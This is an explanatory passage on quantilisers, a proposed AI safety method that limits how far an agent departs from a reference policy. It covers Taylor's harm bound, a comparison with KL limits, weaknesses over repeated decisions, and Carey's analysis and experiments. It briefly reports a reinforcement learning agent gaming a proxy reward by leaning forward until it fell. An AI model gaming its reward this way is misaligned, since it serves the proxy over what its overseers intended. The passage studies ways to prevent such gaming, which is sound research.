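A *quantiliser* limits how much more likely any action can become than it is under the reference. *New paper* (2015), from the AI safety research institute MIRI, summarises the proposal by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor. The agent ranks the reference's actions by expected reward and samples from the top fraction q of the reference's probability, keeping the relative probabilities within that fraction. In the three-action example with q = 0.1, the top tenth consists of all of C's 5% and another 5% from B, so the agent chooses each half the time. With a KL penalty at β = 0.1, it would almost always choose C.

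No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the reference. However harmful each action is, the expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the reference's, or ten times when q is 0.1. Taylor also proved that no other policy with the same limit on harm has a higher expected proxy reward.

For rare disasters, a quantiliser gives a much stronger guarantee than a KL limit does. A quantiliser that samples from the top tenth of the reference distribution diverges from the reference by at most 2.3 nats. Suppose the reference takes a disastrous action once in a billion decisions. An agent with a KL limit of 2.3 nats could take that action about 13% of the time, while the quantiliser would take it at most once in 100 million decisions.

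But the guarantee is relative to the reference, so it doesn't correct for differences between the model and the person. If the model assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to an action the person would never take, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 could take it 1% of the time. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilising to picking at random from a large heap with one rotten apple, and raises the question of where a trusted heap would come from.

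The limit also weakens when the agent makes many decisions. If it quantilises ten decisions separately with q = 0.1, a particular sequence of actions can become ten billion times as likely as under the reference policy. Quantilising whole plans avoids this, but a randomly chosen plan from the top tenth may be only slightly better than an ordinary one.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when the guarantee applies. If the proxy never underrates an action and overrates the demonstrations by k on average, a quantiliser's true reward is at least its proxy reward minus k/q. If the proxy can err in either direction without limit, only plain imitation still has a guarantee.

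Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks by training them to imitate only the demonstrations with the highest proxy rewards. In one task, the agent had to hop forwards but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forwards, and an ordinary reinforcement learning agent leaned until it fell over. Quantilisers earned more true reward than the ordinary agents in all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, and only with q = 0.01. In the other two tasks, they did somewhat worse than imitation. One of these was a pinball game, the only task where the guarantee applied. Carey's quantilisers were networks trained on limited demonstrations, so they only approximated the policy the theory describes.

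A quantiliser restricts good plans as well as bad ones. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) therefore expects general limits on optimisation to reduce performance by more than the added safety justifies.
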